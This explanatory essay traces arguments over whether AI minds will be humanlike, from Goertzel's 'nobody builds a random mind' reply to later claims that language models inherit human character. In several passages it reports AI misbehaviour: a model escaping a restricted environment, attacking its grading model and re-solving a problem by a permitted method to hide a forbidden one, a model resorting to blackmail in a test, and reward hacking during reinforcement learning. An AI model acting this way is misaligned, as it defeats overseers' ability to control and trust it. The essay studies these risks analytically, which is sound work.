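# From "real designs are not arbitrary" to arguments that language models are humanlike by default

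## What did AGI researchers mean when they said real designs are not arbitrary?

Mind design space is the set of all possible minds, and human minds make up a very small part of it. The idea comes from AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it. In the late 2000s several writers in that field, most of them at or near the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), argued that the space is vast and that almost all the minds in it are inhuman. Some of them concluded that a superhuman AI would very probably not care about people. Researchers who were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with at least a person's breadth of ability, replied that nobody builds a random mind. People choose a machine's design, work within tight limits, and then teach the machine.

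After 2020, some observers gave a similar answer based on language models, which had become the most capable AI systems. Language models learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people, and these observers hold that the models start out close to human minds and are easy to steer. Whether the earlier replies to the AGI researchers also rebut this newer claim depends on what each side originally said.

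### The map and the dot

The standard picture of the space of possible minds comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led the founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), he writes that people kept asking him what AIs will be like and what they will do. He calls this a trick question because it assumes that AIs form a natural class the way humans do. Humans share one brain architecture. Evolution also tends to keep a part once many other parts depend on it, which is why animals, plants and bacteria all still use essentially the same molecular machine, ATP synthase. Two AI designs need not share any such inheritance, so they might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

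Yudkowsky then describes a diagram in which a sphere contains all possible minds. All humans fit into a tiny dot, since members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ too much from one another. An ellipse around the dot contains transhuman minds, some of them much smarter than us but still recognisably people. A larger region around the ellipse contains posthuman minds, meaning whatever a transhuman might grow into. The rest of the sphere contains minds in general, including AIs too odd to count even as posthuman. The sphere sits inside a bigger space of optimization processes. Natural selection, which designs complicated things without being a mind, is near the bottom of that space.

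The essay's one piece of arithmetic goes like this. Take only those minds whose complete description fits into a trillion bits. Each bit can go two ways, so there are about $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible descriptions, a number with some 300 billion digits. A claim about every mind in the set, such as "all intelligent minds are kind", fails if a single mind breaks it, so it has that many chances to fail. A claim that at least one mind has some property has the same number of chances to come true. ("Chances" is loose here. Plenty of those descriptions won't amount to a working mind, and Yudkowsky limits himself to properties that are logically consistent.)

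His conclusion from this is fairly modest. He advises against generalising over the whole space, and recommends predicting a particular mind's behaviour from how it is put together instead of imagining what you would do in its place. He doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to build a given kind of mind, which would take a further step beyond showing that the space is wide. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later restatement that uses a billion yes-or-no design choices in place of the trillion bits, explicitly allows for claims about what *most* minds are like.

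### "Nobody is advocating building a random mind"

That further step is the one AGI researchers objected to, and they seem to have encountered it mostly in conversation. The clearest record comes from Ben Goertzel, who chaired the AI company Novamente, founded the AGI conference series and was building an open-source system called OpenCog. The Singularity Institute, which was on the other side of the argument, had helped to fund OpenCog in 2008, and for a while Goertzel held the title of Director of Research at the Institute.

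*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012) is a written exchange between Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute. In his entry for 11 March 2012, Goertzel recalled a guest lecture that Anna Salamon, also of the institute, gave to a class at Rutgers University in 2010. By his account, she told the students that a superhuman AGI would almost surely destroy humanity unless its builders based it on an explicit theory of friendliness. When he asked why, she answered that a mind drawn at random from mind space would have practically no chance of being friendly to us. This is a counting argument, which concludes that an outcome is unlikely because few of the possible cases have it. Goertzel replied that it was irrelevant, because "nobody is advocating building a random mind." Goertzel says Salamon then fell back on the point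 that the risk wasn't zero and the stakes were high.

This is the most direct wording of the objection from the period, but it is one party's paraphrase, given two years after the event. Goertzel says he had much the same argument with several other people from the institute, including Yudkowsky, years before the Rutgers class. Muehlhauser accepted the story only on the condition that Goertzel was remembering correctly, but he conceded that nobody had yet published a clear, formal argument for the strong claim, at least to his satisfaction. Within three weeks, a draft answer to Goertzel appeared on the discussion site LessWrong, titled *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*. The title already emphasizes something other than random draws.

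Goertzel's October 2010 post about the institute's "Scary Idea", which IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) also carried, is the obvious place to look for the objection. It mostly isn't there. The Scary Idea is the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. Goertzel couldn't find a written argument for it, so he assembled one from four premises:

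1. A random mind is very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a roughly humanlike value system may not be good enough.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level it is fairly likely to improve itself at great speed, a "hard takeoff".
4. A hard takeoff from anything short of a provably friendly design will probably go badly for us.

In 2010 Goertzel called the first premise, about random minds, "reasonably plausible", though he wasn't convinced. He wondered whether broad intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other beings, a doubt unrelated to how people pick designs. He agreed much less with the other three premises, and he doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe.

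By 2015 he was stating the objection outright. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) grants that humanlike or human-friendly minds are probably a small fraction of the minds physics allows. But he denies that this fraction tells us how likely the machines people make are to be humanlike or friendly, because "an artificial mind engineered and taught by humans is not random", and neither are its descendants. He points out that thermodynamics also permits your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, and nobody worries about that. He complained that people at the institute kept sliding from "possible" to "highly probable".

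In the same article, Goertzel tends to agree that a human-level AGI created with human-friendly goals and allowed to modify itself freely will very likely stop pursuing those goals eventually. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Bostrom mainly about whether this is likely to end in extinction. So he doesn't think a non-random starting point guarantees that an AGI's values will stay the same.

### Why a real design wouldn't be random

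AGI researchers had three different reasons for saying this, and they seldom kept them apart. They are of quite unequal strength.

The most obvious reason real designs are not arbitrary is that designers choose them. Goertzel told Salamon that he and some others proposed to put a friendly-looking goal system inside a roughly humanlike cognitive architecture, with a stronger tendency than humans have to act rationally on its goals. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) describes the plan in more detail. The designers write one or more "top goals", and the system derives its own subgoals from them. Explicit pursuit of these goals governs much, but not all, of what the system does. Goertzel and Pitt depart from human motivation on purpose, because people with great power and no oversight often abuse it, and because a humanlike mind with no human body,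 parents or childhood would be artificial anyway, with unpredictable ethics. They aim to make friendliness more likely but don't claim to guarantee it.

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist with an AGI project of his own, made nearly the opposite choice. In *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, a mailing-list message of 2 February 2011, Loosemore (2011) proposed copying human motivation but leaving parts of it out. On this view, humans have several motivation modules. Some are altruistic and empathic, while others are selfish or aggressive because evolution favored a species that would fight its way to the top. Loosemore argued that an AGI would not need the selfish and aggressive modules, and that without them it would be a kind of saint. Loosemore also thought the result would be very stable. Many mutually reinforcing constraints would hold the motives in place, and a bizarre new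 motive would have to break a large number of them at once, so random damage would be extremely unlikely to produce a violent AGI.

Loosemore, Goertzel and Pitt agreed that the designer decides, but they disagreed about which decision is safe. Loosemore's project described the usual AI control mechanisms as inherently unstable, while Goertzel and Pitt thought that a powerful system with closely humanlike motives could pose significant risk. This disagreement somewhat weakens the objection, because even if a design isn't arbitrary, its designers may still be wrong about what they will get.

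Designers may also not be aiming at anything good. J. Storrs Hall agrees with Goertzel only in part. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of the 2007 book *Beyond AI*, Hall writes that AIs will lack our animal heritage and be "constructed entirely of human ideas", from which wise builders could pick the best. But Hall also expects AI to come mainly from corporations and the military, with a wide variety of goals, and thinks it almost certain that someone will build an AI with no conscience at all, probably within two decades. In The Futurist's *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), Hall had agreed that machines patterned on human brains would have our values built in, but added that a shortcut without that safeguard seemed all too likely. A system that a company builds to serve its bottom line is far from a random draw, but it needn't be friendly.

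Limited computing power is another reason real designs are not arbitrary. Yudkowsky's trillion-bit limit restricts the length of a mind's description, but not how long the mind takes to think. A real machine has to produce answers in reasonable time on hardware somebody can pay for, which presumably rules out most of the sphere. This is an early form of the narrowness claim that the minds people can build fill only a small part of mind design space.

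Goertzel's version, from 10 March 2012, concerns goals. The dialogue's running example was a superintelligence whose goal was to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel doubted that such a thing could exist. He reasoned that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation compared with other mental processes, so a real intelligence would run partly on implicit goals, in constant interaction with its surroundings, and might naturally drift away from some goals and toward others. He suspected it would drift away from the Mickey Mouse goal, but said that he had no rigorous argument for this and that the other side had none for the opposite.

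The two sides had different kinds of AI in mind. Muehlhauser would have built an AI with the most accurate possible model of the world by approximating Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable explanation of the data and favours the short ones. Goertzel borrowed ideas from that theory but doubted that anyone could base a practical system on it. An AI's goal looks much less like a free choice if you think of AI as a collection of methods that barely fit on the available hardware than if you think of it as an approximation to a perfect reasoner that can be given any goal.

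Loosemore had gone further some years before. *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (Loosemore 2005) claims that one architecture, an intellect with a separate motivation system underneath, is "going to be necessary" for an intelligent machine. The message cites Loosemore's background in cognitive science but otherwise takes the claim as given, so the computing argument had less support than the other two. Goertzel also acknowledged a drawback in the IEET post: he strongly suspected that a highly intelligent system on realistic hardware would have to be unpredictable to some degree. Even if only a small part of mind space can be built, the minds in it might still be hard to predict.

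The last reason is upbringing. On 21 January 2012 Goertzel described OpenCog as perhaps half implemented. He thought the complete system would be a sort of childlike idiot savant that people would have to educate, vaguely the way parents and teachers educate children. Goertzel and Pitt planned for human players in a shared game world to act as teachers, rewarding or reproaching the system for its moral choices and explaining why. The system would also watch how they treated other people. The lessons would match its stage of development, so it would learn about sharing before theories of justice. The teachers would have to follow the rules they taught, because the system would notice if they didn't.

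Goertzel had given the reason for this in 2010. He argued that human values are fuzzy and shifting, and that people know them mostly through habit, empathy and memory of particular episodes, so the best way to pass them on to an AGI is probably to interact with it in real life. In hindsight, this looks like an early argument for teaching values through examples instead of writing them down, though he imagined a machine that would learn by living among people rather than by reading what they had written. Hall did expect advanced AIs to read the whole literature of moral philosophy and understand it better than we do. But he assumed they would already be intelligent when they read it, whereas a language model gets much of its intelligence from reading.

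The Singularity Institute did see a role for teaching. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, written during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky (2008) expected a well-designed AI to learn from a small group of programmer-teachers and later from "a huge pool of e-data". The disagreement, already under way in June 2006, was over whether lessons instil the values the teacher intends. In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) defended a proposal to shape AI through reinforcement learning and supervised learning (learning from examples labelled with the right answer). Yudkowsky held that the problem he had raised applied to such methods in general, and Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated this. Goertzel himself granted in 2015 that an AI that absorbs human values from its dealings with people could still learn the wrong lessons.

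### The old replies

Yudkowsky's side had answers that don't require anyone to draw a mind at random. There are five of them, roughly:

- Mind space is so broad that nobody can infer good behaviour from intelligence alone, so breadth removes any guarantee.
- A machine can understand human values very well without holding them.
- Builders do not reliably get the mind they intend, however carefully they choose its goals or its lessons.
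- A near miss can be ruinous, because leaving out or distorting even a small part of human values could spoil the outcome (the thesis of value fragility).
- A machine that resembles us early on may not go on resembling us, especially if it improves itself quickly.

### How a language model learns

Goertzel, Loosemore and Muehlhauser all pictured someone deliberately designing the part of the machine that determines its goals. Nobody does that with a language model. Its makers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which an automatic procedure then tunes in stages.

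In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. The training program shows it a passage, mostly human writing from the web, books and computer code, and the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The program then looks at what actually came next and computes a penalty, the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{actual next word} \mid \text{the words before it})$$

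The penalty is about 0.69 if the model gave the right word a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. The program adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words. Training keeps whatever parameter settings reduce the penalty. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, contrasts this with animals, whose every capacity exists because it once helped an ancestor survive and reproduce.

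Predicting text well takes much more than grammar. For example, the next line of a quarrel is easier to predict with some understanding of what each person wants. But pretraining produces a model that continues text, not yet an assistant. If it is given a question, it may well continue with four more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

Post-training turns the text predictor into something people can use. Developers usually start with sample conversations in which the assistant answers the way they want, and train the model to predict those answers. Then people or other AI systems pick the better of two answers, and developers use these choices to train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones.

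Much of that pushing uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a person, another model, or an automatic check such as whether a computer program passes its tests. Training then makes the model more likely to do what it did in the high-scoring attempts, regardless of why they scored well, so a trick that fools the grader is reinforced as much as an honest solution. Developers now use this method heavily to train models for mathematics, programming and long tasks on a computer. In this kind of training, the model learns largely from text it has written itself.

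## How did the objection return after AI began to learn from human text?

Language models should have defeated the old objection if it had rested entirely on engineers' choices, because engineers don't write a model's goals and can't say what most of its parameters do. The objection returned, but its main argument was now that a model that learns from human writing absorbs much of what people are like.

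The newer argument mixes three claims:

- The narrowness claim, familiar from the argument about computing power, is that people can build only a small share of possible minds.
- The inheritance claim is that training on human text gives a model humanlike concepts, motives or character.
- The steerability claim is that developers can reliably shape what such a model wants and does.

A person can hold one of these claims and reject another. The minds we can build could all resemble one another without resembling ours. A model could inherit a human character that its developers can't change, which isn't reassuring if the character is bad. And a machine with nothing human about it might still be easy to steer.

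### Two ideas from 2010

The philosopher David Chalmers based *The Singularity* (2010) on a talk he gave at the Singularity Institute's 2009 summit. The paper divides the routes to smarter-than-human AI by their starting point. Human-based AI is either an enhanced person or an emulation, a working computer copy of someone's brain. Chalmers expects it to keep the basic values of its human source, although details could shift. For example, emulations that value their own survival might value emulations more than the rest of us do. Human-based AI would also have our faults, but at least we understand those well.

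Non-human-based AI is everything else, and someone has to give it values. A programmer may be able to write them directly. Chalmers notes that if the system learns instead, we don't directly control how it ends up. We can influence only its starting state, learning algorithm and training, for example by rewarding some kinds of action. He advises trying for human-based AI first.

A language model fits this scheme badly. It counts as non-human-based because it isn't made by scanning a brain, and it gets its values by the less controllable route, yet nearly everything it first learns from is human. In discussing safety, Chalmers warns that a vastly superhuman AI with access to our writing could model our psychology and talk its way out of confinement. He therefore recommends keeping early systems in a virtual world and telling them as little about us as possible.

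In the same year, *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (Cannell, 2010) also proposed keeping AIs in a virtual world, but while Chalmers wanted them not to know about people, Jacob Cannell wanted them to believe they were people. Cannell proposed raising a community of AIs inside a simulation, using a design loosely based on the human brain, which he considered a reasonably efficient way to build AI. They would be friendly to humans because they would think like humans. Their operators could listen to their inner monologues and pause or rewind the simulation.

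Readers on LessWrong criticized the scheme. One compared it to ten-year-olds trying to dupe a brilliant and manipulative adult. Another pointed out that humans aren't remotely friendly in the sense that matters here, so an AI that thinks like a human needn't be friendly either. Cannell conceded that friendliness in an AI is a much higher standard than ordinary human morality, and defended the simulation as one safeguard among several. The second reader's objection applies equally to a model that gets its human character from text.

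Cannell supplied more of the theory in 2015, in a post called *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. *A Decade Later* (2025), an anniversary note from Vast.ai, the company Cannell runs, states the thesis that the brain is a general-purpose learning system, not a patchwork of specialised modules that the genes program. This matters for AI because two quite different learners could end up fairly similar after studying the same material if most of a mind's contents are learned. If those contents come mostly from evolved modules instead, a machine without the modules will lack what makes us human, however much it reads.

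### Wentworth's route through natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher who works on formalizing abstraction (AXRP podcast interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, 2022), reached a much more cautious version of this hope without relying on brains or human text. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he asks what happens if deep learning continues with more data and whatever architectures seem to work. He gives about a 10% chance that this produces an AI aligned with human values.

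Wentworth starts with the difficulty of locating human values inside a predictive model. A program that simulated every molecule in a group of people could predict anything they do, so it would contain their values somewhere, but nothing in it would mark where. To aim an AI at those values, you would need a way to pick them out from the molecular detail, which Wentworth calls the embedding, and good prediction alone doesn't supply it.

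Neural networks that learn purely by prediction often have a simple marker for "tree", such as a single neuron or one direction in the activity of a few neurons, even though the same reasoning suggests they shouldn't. This happens across a fair variety of architectures and datasets, so it can't depend on anything very special about one network.

Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction. Someone looking at a tree from across a field learns nothing about the exact positions of its molecules, because random disturbances in between wipe that information out. What does reach a distant observer fits into a short summary. If $X$ is the complete state of the tree and $Y$ is anything far away from it, then a good summary $f(X)$ predicts $Y$ about as well as the full description would:

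$$P(Y \mid X) \approx P(Y \mid f(X))$$

The abstraction is natural if roughly the same summary works under different definitions of "far away." The molecular simulation doesn't need summaries because it tracks everything. A real network can't track that much detail, so if it predicts well, it has probably learned the summaries.

Yudkowsky's essays on value, which Wentworth expects readers to know, suggest that human values aren't like that. They describe values as a heap of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Wentworth answers that a tree is also a biological mess, yet "tree" is still a natural abstraction. He argues that "human" should be one for the same reason, and he expects people to have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, as one separable part of the summary. He gives a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems will end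 up with a simple embedding of human values. The comparison with branching patterns looks like the weakest step in the argument, because you can see a branching pattern from a distance, whereas you have to infer what somebody values from what they do, and even people who know each other well get it wrong.

So far the network only has a model of our values. In the second stage, developers train it on feedback about what people want. The feedback is always a stand-in for human values, because it records what somebody approved at the time, including their mistakes. The network can score well by using the model of human values it already has, or by modelling how the feedback came about. Wentworth hopes it does the former. For that, the feedback has to be good enough to point towards human values but too noisy for the network to work out how developers collected it. He says that feedback meeting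 both conditions may not exist.

Given a simple embedding, he puts the odds of success at 10–20%. Multiplying this by the 70% gives 7–14%, hence his overall estimate of about 10%. He mainly expects failure through a kind of deception, because people who keep whichever systems seem to behave well are selecting for systems that look right. He roughly halves the estimate for the long run, because the first aligned AI would have to help align its successors, and nobody would have a sure way to tell that it was aligned.

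Despite the essay's title, Wentworth thinks alignment probably will not happen by default. But he thinks the rare success would be unusually good, because the AI would be pursuing a basically correct model of human values and could design a successor without magnifying earlier errors. The important change in the objection is that no engineer has to choose or write the values, which come from regularities in the world that any good predictor would pick up.

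### The argument reaches language models

In early 2023, Yudkowsky again described the sphere of possible minds on the Bankless podcast, with all humans in one tiny corner of it. Quintin Pope replied that March in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), putting the chance of doom at around 5%. He argued that the powerful minds we could soon build cluster on thin strands within mind space. Earlier writers had also claimed that such minds occupy a narrow part of the space, but Pope put more emphasis on data. Nearly all the text available for training a powerful AI comes from people, and he thinks the data shape the resulting mind more than the details of the learning method do.

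In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, published in April, Cannell (2023) compares language-model training to distillation, a standard technique for copying a neural network you can't open up. You collect many examples of the network's inputs and outputs, and train a second network to reproduce them. Cannell argues that the internet is a huge collection of outputs from human brains, so training on it partly distills human minds, and the width of mind space becomes "completely irrelevant". As evidence, he lists ways the models of the time resembled us. They could write poems and code but had trouble multiplying numbers, and they were susceptible to flattery.

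Cannell says that he and others predicted this well in advance. That is partly fair, because the 2010 proposal did predict humanlike AI. But the AI was supposed to become humanlike through a brainlike design and a simulated life, and reading what people had written played no part. In 2023 he says that distillation defeats the argument that AI will be misaligned by default, but doesn't strongly imply that it will be aligned by default. He writes that AI is dangerous "for we are dangerous", and thinks that if it does end humanity, it will probably do so by slowly outcompeting us economically.

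In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri takes the inheritance argument further but is still worried. Viteri argues that the space of minds that work well is fairly small, and that for a sufficiently capable AI, training matters more than hardware or architecture. Values are built out of concepts, so if capable minds converge on the same concepts, they may converge on values too. Viteri expects that octopuses who invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, would by then have reasonably human values, because they would have needed factories, supply chains and some way of cooperating on a planetary scale.

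But Viteri expects AI to become smart before it becomes wise, because the pressure towards good values acts slowly and AI develops quickly. It might later look back with regret on the "teenage years" in which it killed people. Viteri thinks alignment researchers should act like good parents and make sure that AI becomes wise before it becomes powerful.

During 2023 Pope moved from answering Yudkowsky to campaigning. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* quotes him on an effort, with others who don't expect doom, to put their view before the public. That September he won a $50,000 first prize from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for an essay against a well-known scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly improve and its human values don't keep up. By December he and Nora Belrose had a website, AI Optimists, and a joint essay, *AI is easy to control*. The essay's central argument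 is that AI can be steered because developers can directly adjust a network's internals and control what it learns from, which nobody can do to a person. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, reports that the essay puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Steven Byrnes welcomed the essay, though he is much more pessimistic.

### From rebuttal to theory

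In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) challenge a later version of the pessimistic case, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. This version relies less on the size of mind space and more on evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream, nobody can predict what trained AIs will want once they have power. As their title suggests, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu add a demand for predictions that evidence could contradict.

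In 2026 the inheritance claim began to appear as a research hypothesis rather than as a reply to an opponent. *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026) criticises the common assumption that pretraining produces a capable but neutral base, without much character, which post-training then shapes. It cites work by Ji and colleagues on "alignment elasticity", the finding that language models resist further training and revert to tendencies they learned in pretraining. This finding supports the inheritance claim, but it also implies that steering is harder than the optimists of 2023 suggested, at least for a developer who relies on post-training. If the early tendencies are hard to overwrite, it is better to influence them during pretraining, by changing the text.

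A month later, in February 2026, a leading developer adopted a version of the claim. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* states that AI assistants are humanlike by default, and that the company wouldn't know how to train one that wasn't. In this theory, the model learns to simulate a humanlike character in pretraining, and post-training refines it. Anthropic thus attributes much of the assistant's character to the training text, whereas Goertzel and Pitt had planned to write the top goals themselves. Anthropic cautions that post-training might also give a model goals of its own, separate from the character's, and that the theory may fit less well as post-training grows, which it did substantially during 2025.

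Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (April 2026) has the fullest argument for inheritance. It is far more hopeful than Wentworth's *Alignment By Default*, and says we should expect partial alignment in models that learn by predicting human text.

The essay's reasoning starts from the norms in language. A promise binds the speaker, an accusation calls for a reply, and an excuse admits a standard while pleading an exception. A model can't predict what comes next in such exchanges without learning how they work. The essay calls what the model learns a normative prior, a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer, and how ideas like help and harm relate to each other. It then suggests that meaning and use may be inseparable. If so, a model can't learn what words mean without learning the norms for using them, and a system whose skill is applying those norms may be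 unable to be indifferent to them. Post-training selects from behaviour the model already has.

This puts the essay in tension with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. The essay accepts the thesis as a logical claim but objects to how people used it to forecast real systems. They pictured a machine with a separately specified objective, and developers never built such a machine. Goertzel made much the same objection to sliding from "possible" to "highly probable".

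The essay cites as evidence a March 2026 study that tested how well models, before and after post-training, predicted thousands of human decisions in strategic games. In games with several rounds, where people reciprocate and retaliate, the pretrained models predicted human behaviour better by nearly ten to one. In single-round games, the post-trained models did better. This fits the idea that models absorb from pretraining how people really treat one another. But it does little to show whether what they absorbed is benign, since retaliation is part of it.

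The hardest case for the essay is Mythos, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that the company considered its most aligned so far. Anthropic documented that Mythos broke out of a restricted environment and posted details of the exploit on obscure public websites. It also tried to attack another model that was grading its work. In rare cases it reached an answer by a forbidden method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. The essay interprets this behavior as a desperate professional's corner-cutting and concludes that models "inherit all of us", the bad along with the good. It cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model resorted to blackmail more often in a test after researchers strengthened an internal pattern linked to desperation. Anthropic traces such patterns to pretraining.

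One obvious worry is that a theory which explains both good and bad behaviour by inheritance can't be disproved. The essay raises this itself and names two results that would count against the theory. One is pretrained models whose tendency towards human behaviour doesn't vary with how a prompt frames the situation. The other is an agent trained without human data that developers can align as readily as a language model. These are reasonable tests of whether human text shapes a model, but they don't test whether the resulting model is safe. An employee who hides a forbidden method from the auditors is recognisably human, but would still be dangerous if they could also break into most computer systems.

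The essay's other argument, that strong orthogonality should already have produced clear catastrophes, is weaker. Orthogonality is a thesis about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't imply how often bad ones should occur.

### Who holds which claim

| | Narrowness | Inheritance | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Takes no position | For enhanced or emulated humans | Partial, if the system learns |
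| Cannell | Yes, for learning methods | Yes | Makes no firm claim |
| Wentworth | For concepts only | Concepts likely, motives unlikely | No, success would take luck |
| Pope, alone and with Belrose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Viteri | Yes | Yes, through training | A goal for researchers |
| Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu | Not the issue | Reject the case for alien drives | Reject the evolution argument against it |
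| Anthropic | Not the issue | Yes, for the assistant's character | Within the range of learned characters |
| Cosmos Institute | Mentions it in passing | Yes | Partial, and easy to undo |

Pope is the only one of these authors who clearly holds all three. The Cosmos Institute's entry reflects its admission that hostile retraining can remove the effects of post-training with surprisingly little data. Goertzel would have a separate row, with live teaching in place of the human text listed for most of the others.

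### Resemblance or influence?

There is little sign that the later authors took any of this from Goertzel, Loosemore or Hall. The main thing they have in common with the AGI researchers is that most of them also argue against Yudkowsky. Cannell quotes the line about the petunia from Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, and says that he first criticised the idea when it was new. Pope responds to a spoken version of the same idea. Wentworth builds on Yudkowsky's essays about value, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu respond to his more recent work. The Cosmos Institute essay instead names Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

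When these writers credit someone on their own side, it is someone other than Goertzel. Pope links to Cannell's posts on the brain, and Cannell commends Pope's critique. Viteri cites Cannell's 2015 post and the idea of natural abstractions. Cannell's own acknowledged forerunner is Hans Moravec, the roboticist who wrote in the 1980s of intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children". So one real line of influence runs through Cannell, not Goertzel. Anthropic credits only "ideas discussed by many others", which is too vague to trace.

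Even the closest matches rest on different grounds. In the post that IEET carried, Goertzel doubted that human value was fragile, because it had already changed greatly and taken many forms. The Cosmos Institute essay doubts it because the fragility argument assumed a kind of machine that developers didn't build. Viteri's call for good parenting resembles Goertzel's plan to educate OpenCog, but Viteri bases it on the "bitter lesson", the observation that general learning methods with more computing power beat systems that rely on built-in human knowledge. That lesson counts against elaborate hand-built architectures like OpenCog.

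Chalmers came closest to connecting the two periods. He cited Yudkowsky on provably friendly AI, and Goertzel, in his exchange with Muehlhauser, used Chalmers's paper as the standard of rigour that the Singularity Institute should meet. But the later arguments about language models don't use Chalmers's category of human-based AI.

Some ideas may have spread without being cited. Cannell was posting on LessWrong in 2010, the year of Goertzel's "Scary Idea" post, and Goertzel's exchange with Muehlhauser appeared on the same site two years later. But the objection is also easy to reinvent. Anyone who hears that a mind picked at random would be unfriendly is likely to object that nobody picks minds at random, and nothing in the written record indicates that Pope or Wentworth needed to get the idea from Goertzel.

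## Does the size of mind space say anything about the AI we will build?

The usual answer to that complaint is that nobody proposed picking minds at random, and that the sphere with its human dot was only meant to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. Whether this defence is fair depends on the text, because writers have used the picture to support two different claims. The possibility claim is that unfriendly minds exist somewhere in the space, so nobody can take friendliness for granted. The probability claim is that the AI people build will most likely be unfriendly.

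### Which claim did they make?

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay and Arbital both make the possibility claim. Arbital also gives the size of the space as a reason for some hope, because if most mind designs have a property we dislike, a space that large may well contain one without it.

Later texts go further, to varying degrees. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges collects passages to show that a random draw has always been at the core of the pessimists' case. In one, from a list of theses published in 2013, Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) would do nothing we'd find worthwhile with the galaxy. Gyges considers this pretty conclusive. But the passage only describes what a random goal would lead to, and Yudkowsky could believe it without expecting anyone to build a machine with such a goal. Still, it would be an odd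 thing to worry about unless real goals were somewhat like random ones.

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* omits this condition. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares call a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained," which is a probability claim about every training method. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu interpret the book's central thesis slightly more narrowly, as the claim that methods resembling today's will produce alien preferences. The reason given on the book's companion website is that there are many ways to perform well in training. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore now counting only the minds that would perform well in training, rather than all possible minds.

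*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, published in April 2023 by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows most clearly how one claim leads to the other. Bensinger imagines drawing a random plan from all the plans anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. We know only that the plan would achieve something superhumanly hard, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He argues that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because most plans for very hard goals work better if they include gathering resources and removing threats. Humans are made of useful atoms and could build a rival AI.

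So far this describes an imaginary draw. Bensinger then claims that current machine learning is on track to produce systems that are, in the ways that matter, more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans. The claim that real training resembles a random draw, even though nobody picks at random, needs its own evidence. He argues that human decency depends on a lot of complicated machinery in the brain, and that a system can predict people without being like them, just as you can model clouds without being a cloud.

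"Nobody assumed a random draw" is therefore a good defence of the 2008 essay but a poor one of the argument Goertzel remembered from Rutgers. The argument in Bensinger's post works only if we assume something quite close to a random draw.

### A thousand minds in a trillion

Suppose there are a trillion possible minds and only a thousand of them are friendly. Someone who picks one at random gets a friendly mind one time in a billion. Now suppose that people train a mind instead, and that training makes each friendly mind $w$ times as likely as each of the others. Then

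$$P(\text{friendly}) = \frac{1000\,w}{1000\,w + (10^{12} - 1000)}$$

| How strongly training favours each friendly mind ($w$) | Chance of a friendly mind |
|---|---|
| 1 (a random pick) | 1 in a billion |
| 1 billion | about 50% |
| 100 billion | about 99% |

Every row has the same space of minds and the same number of friendly ones. Training could also give the same hundred-billionfold advantage to a thousand unfriendly minds that behave well whenever somebody tests them, and the chance of a friendly one would then fall to about 1 in 100 billion. The same count is compatible with almost any chance of a friendly mind, depending on the distribution that training samples from.

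Training needs little information to overcome a factor of 100 billion. A perfectly informative yes-or-no answer doubles the odds, so 37 of them would be enough. A real mind space is enormously bigger and would need many more, but pretraining on trillions of words provides plenty of information. It is harder to tell whether that information bears on what a machine wants, or only on how it behaves when observed.

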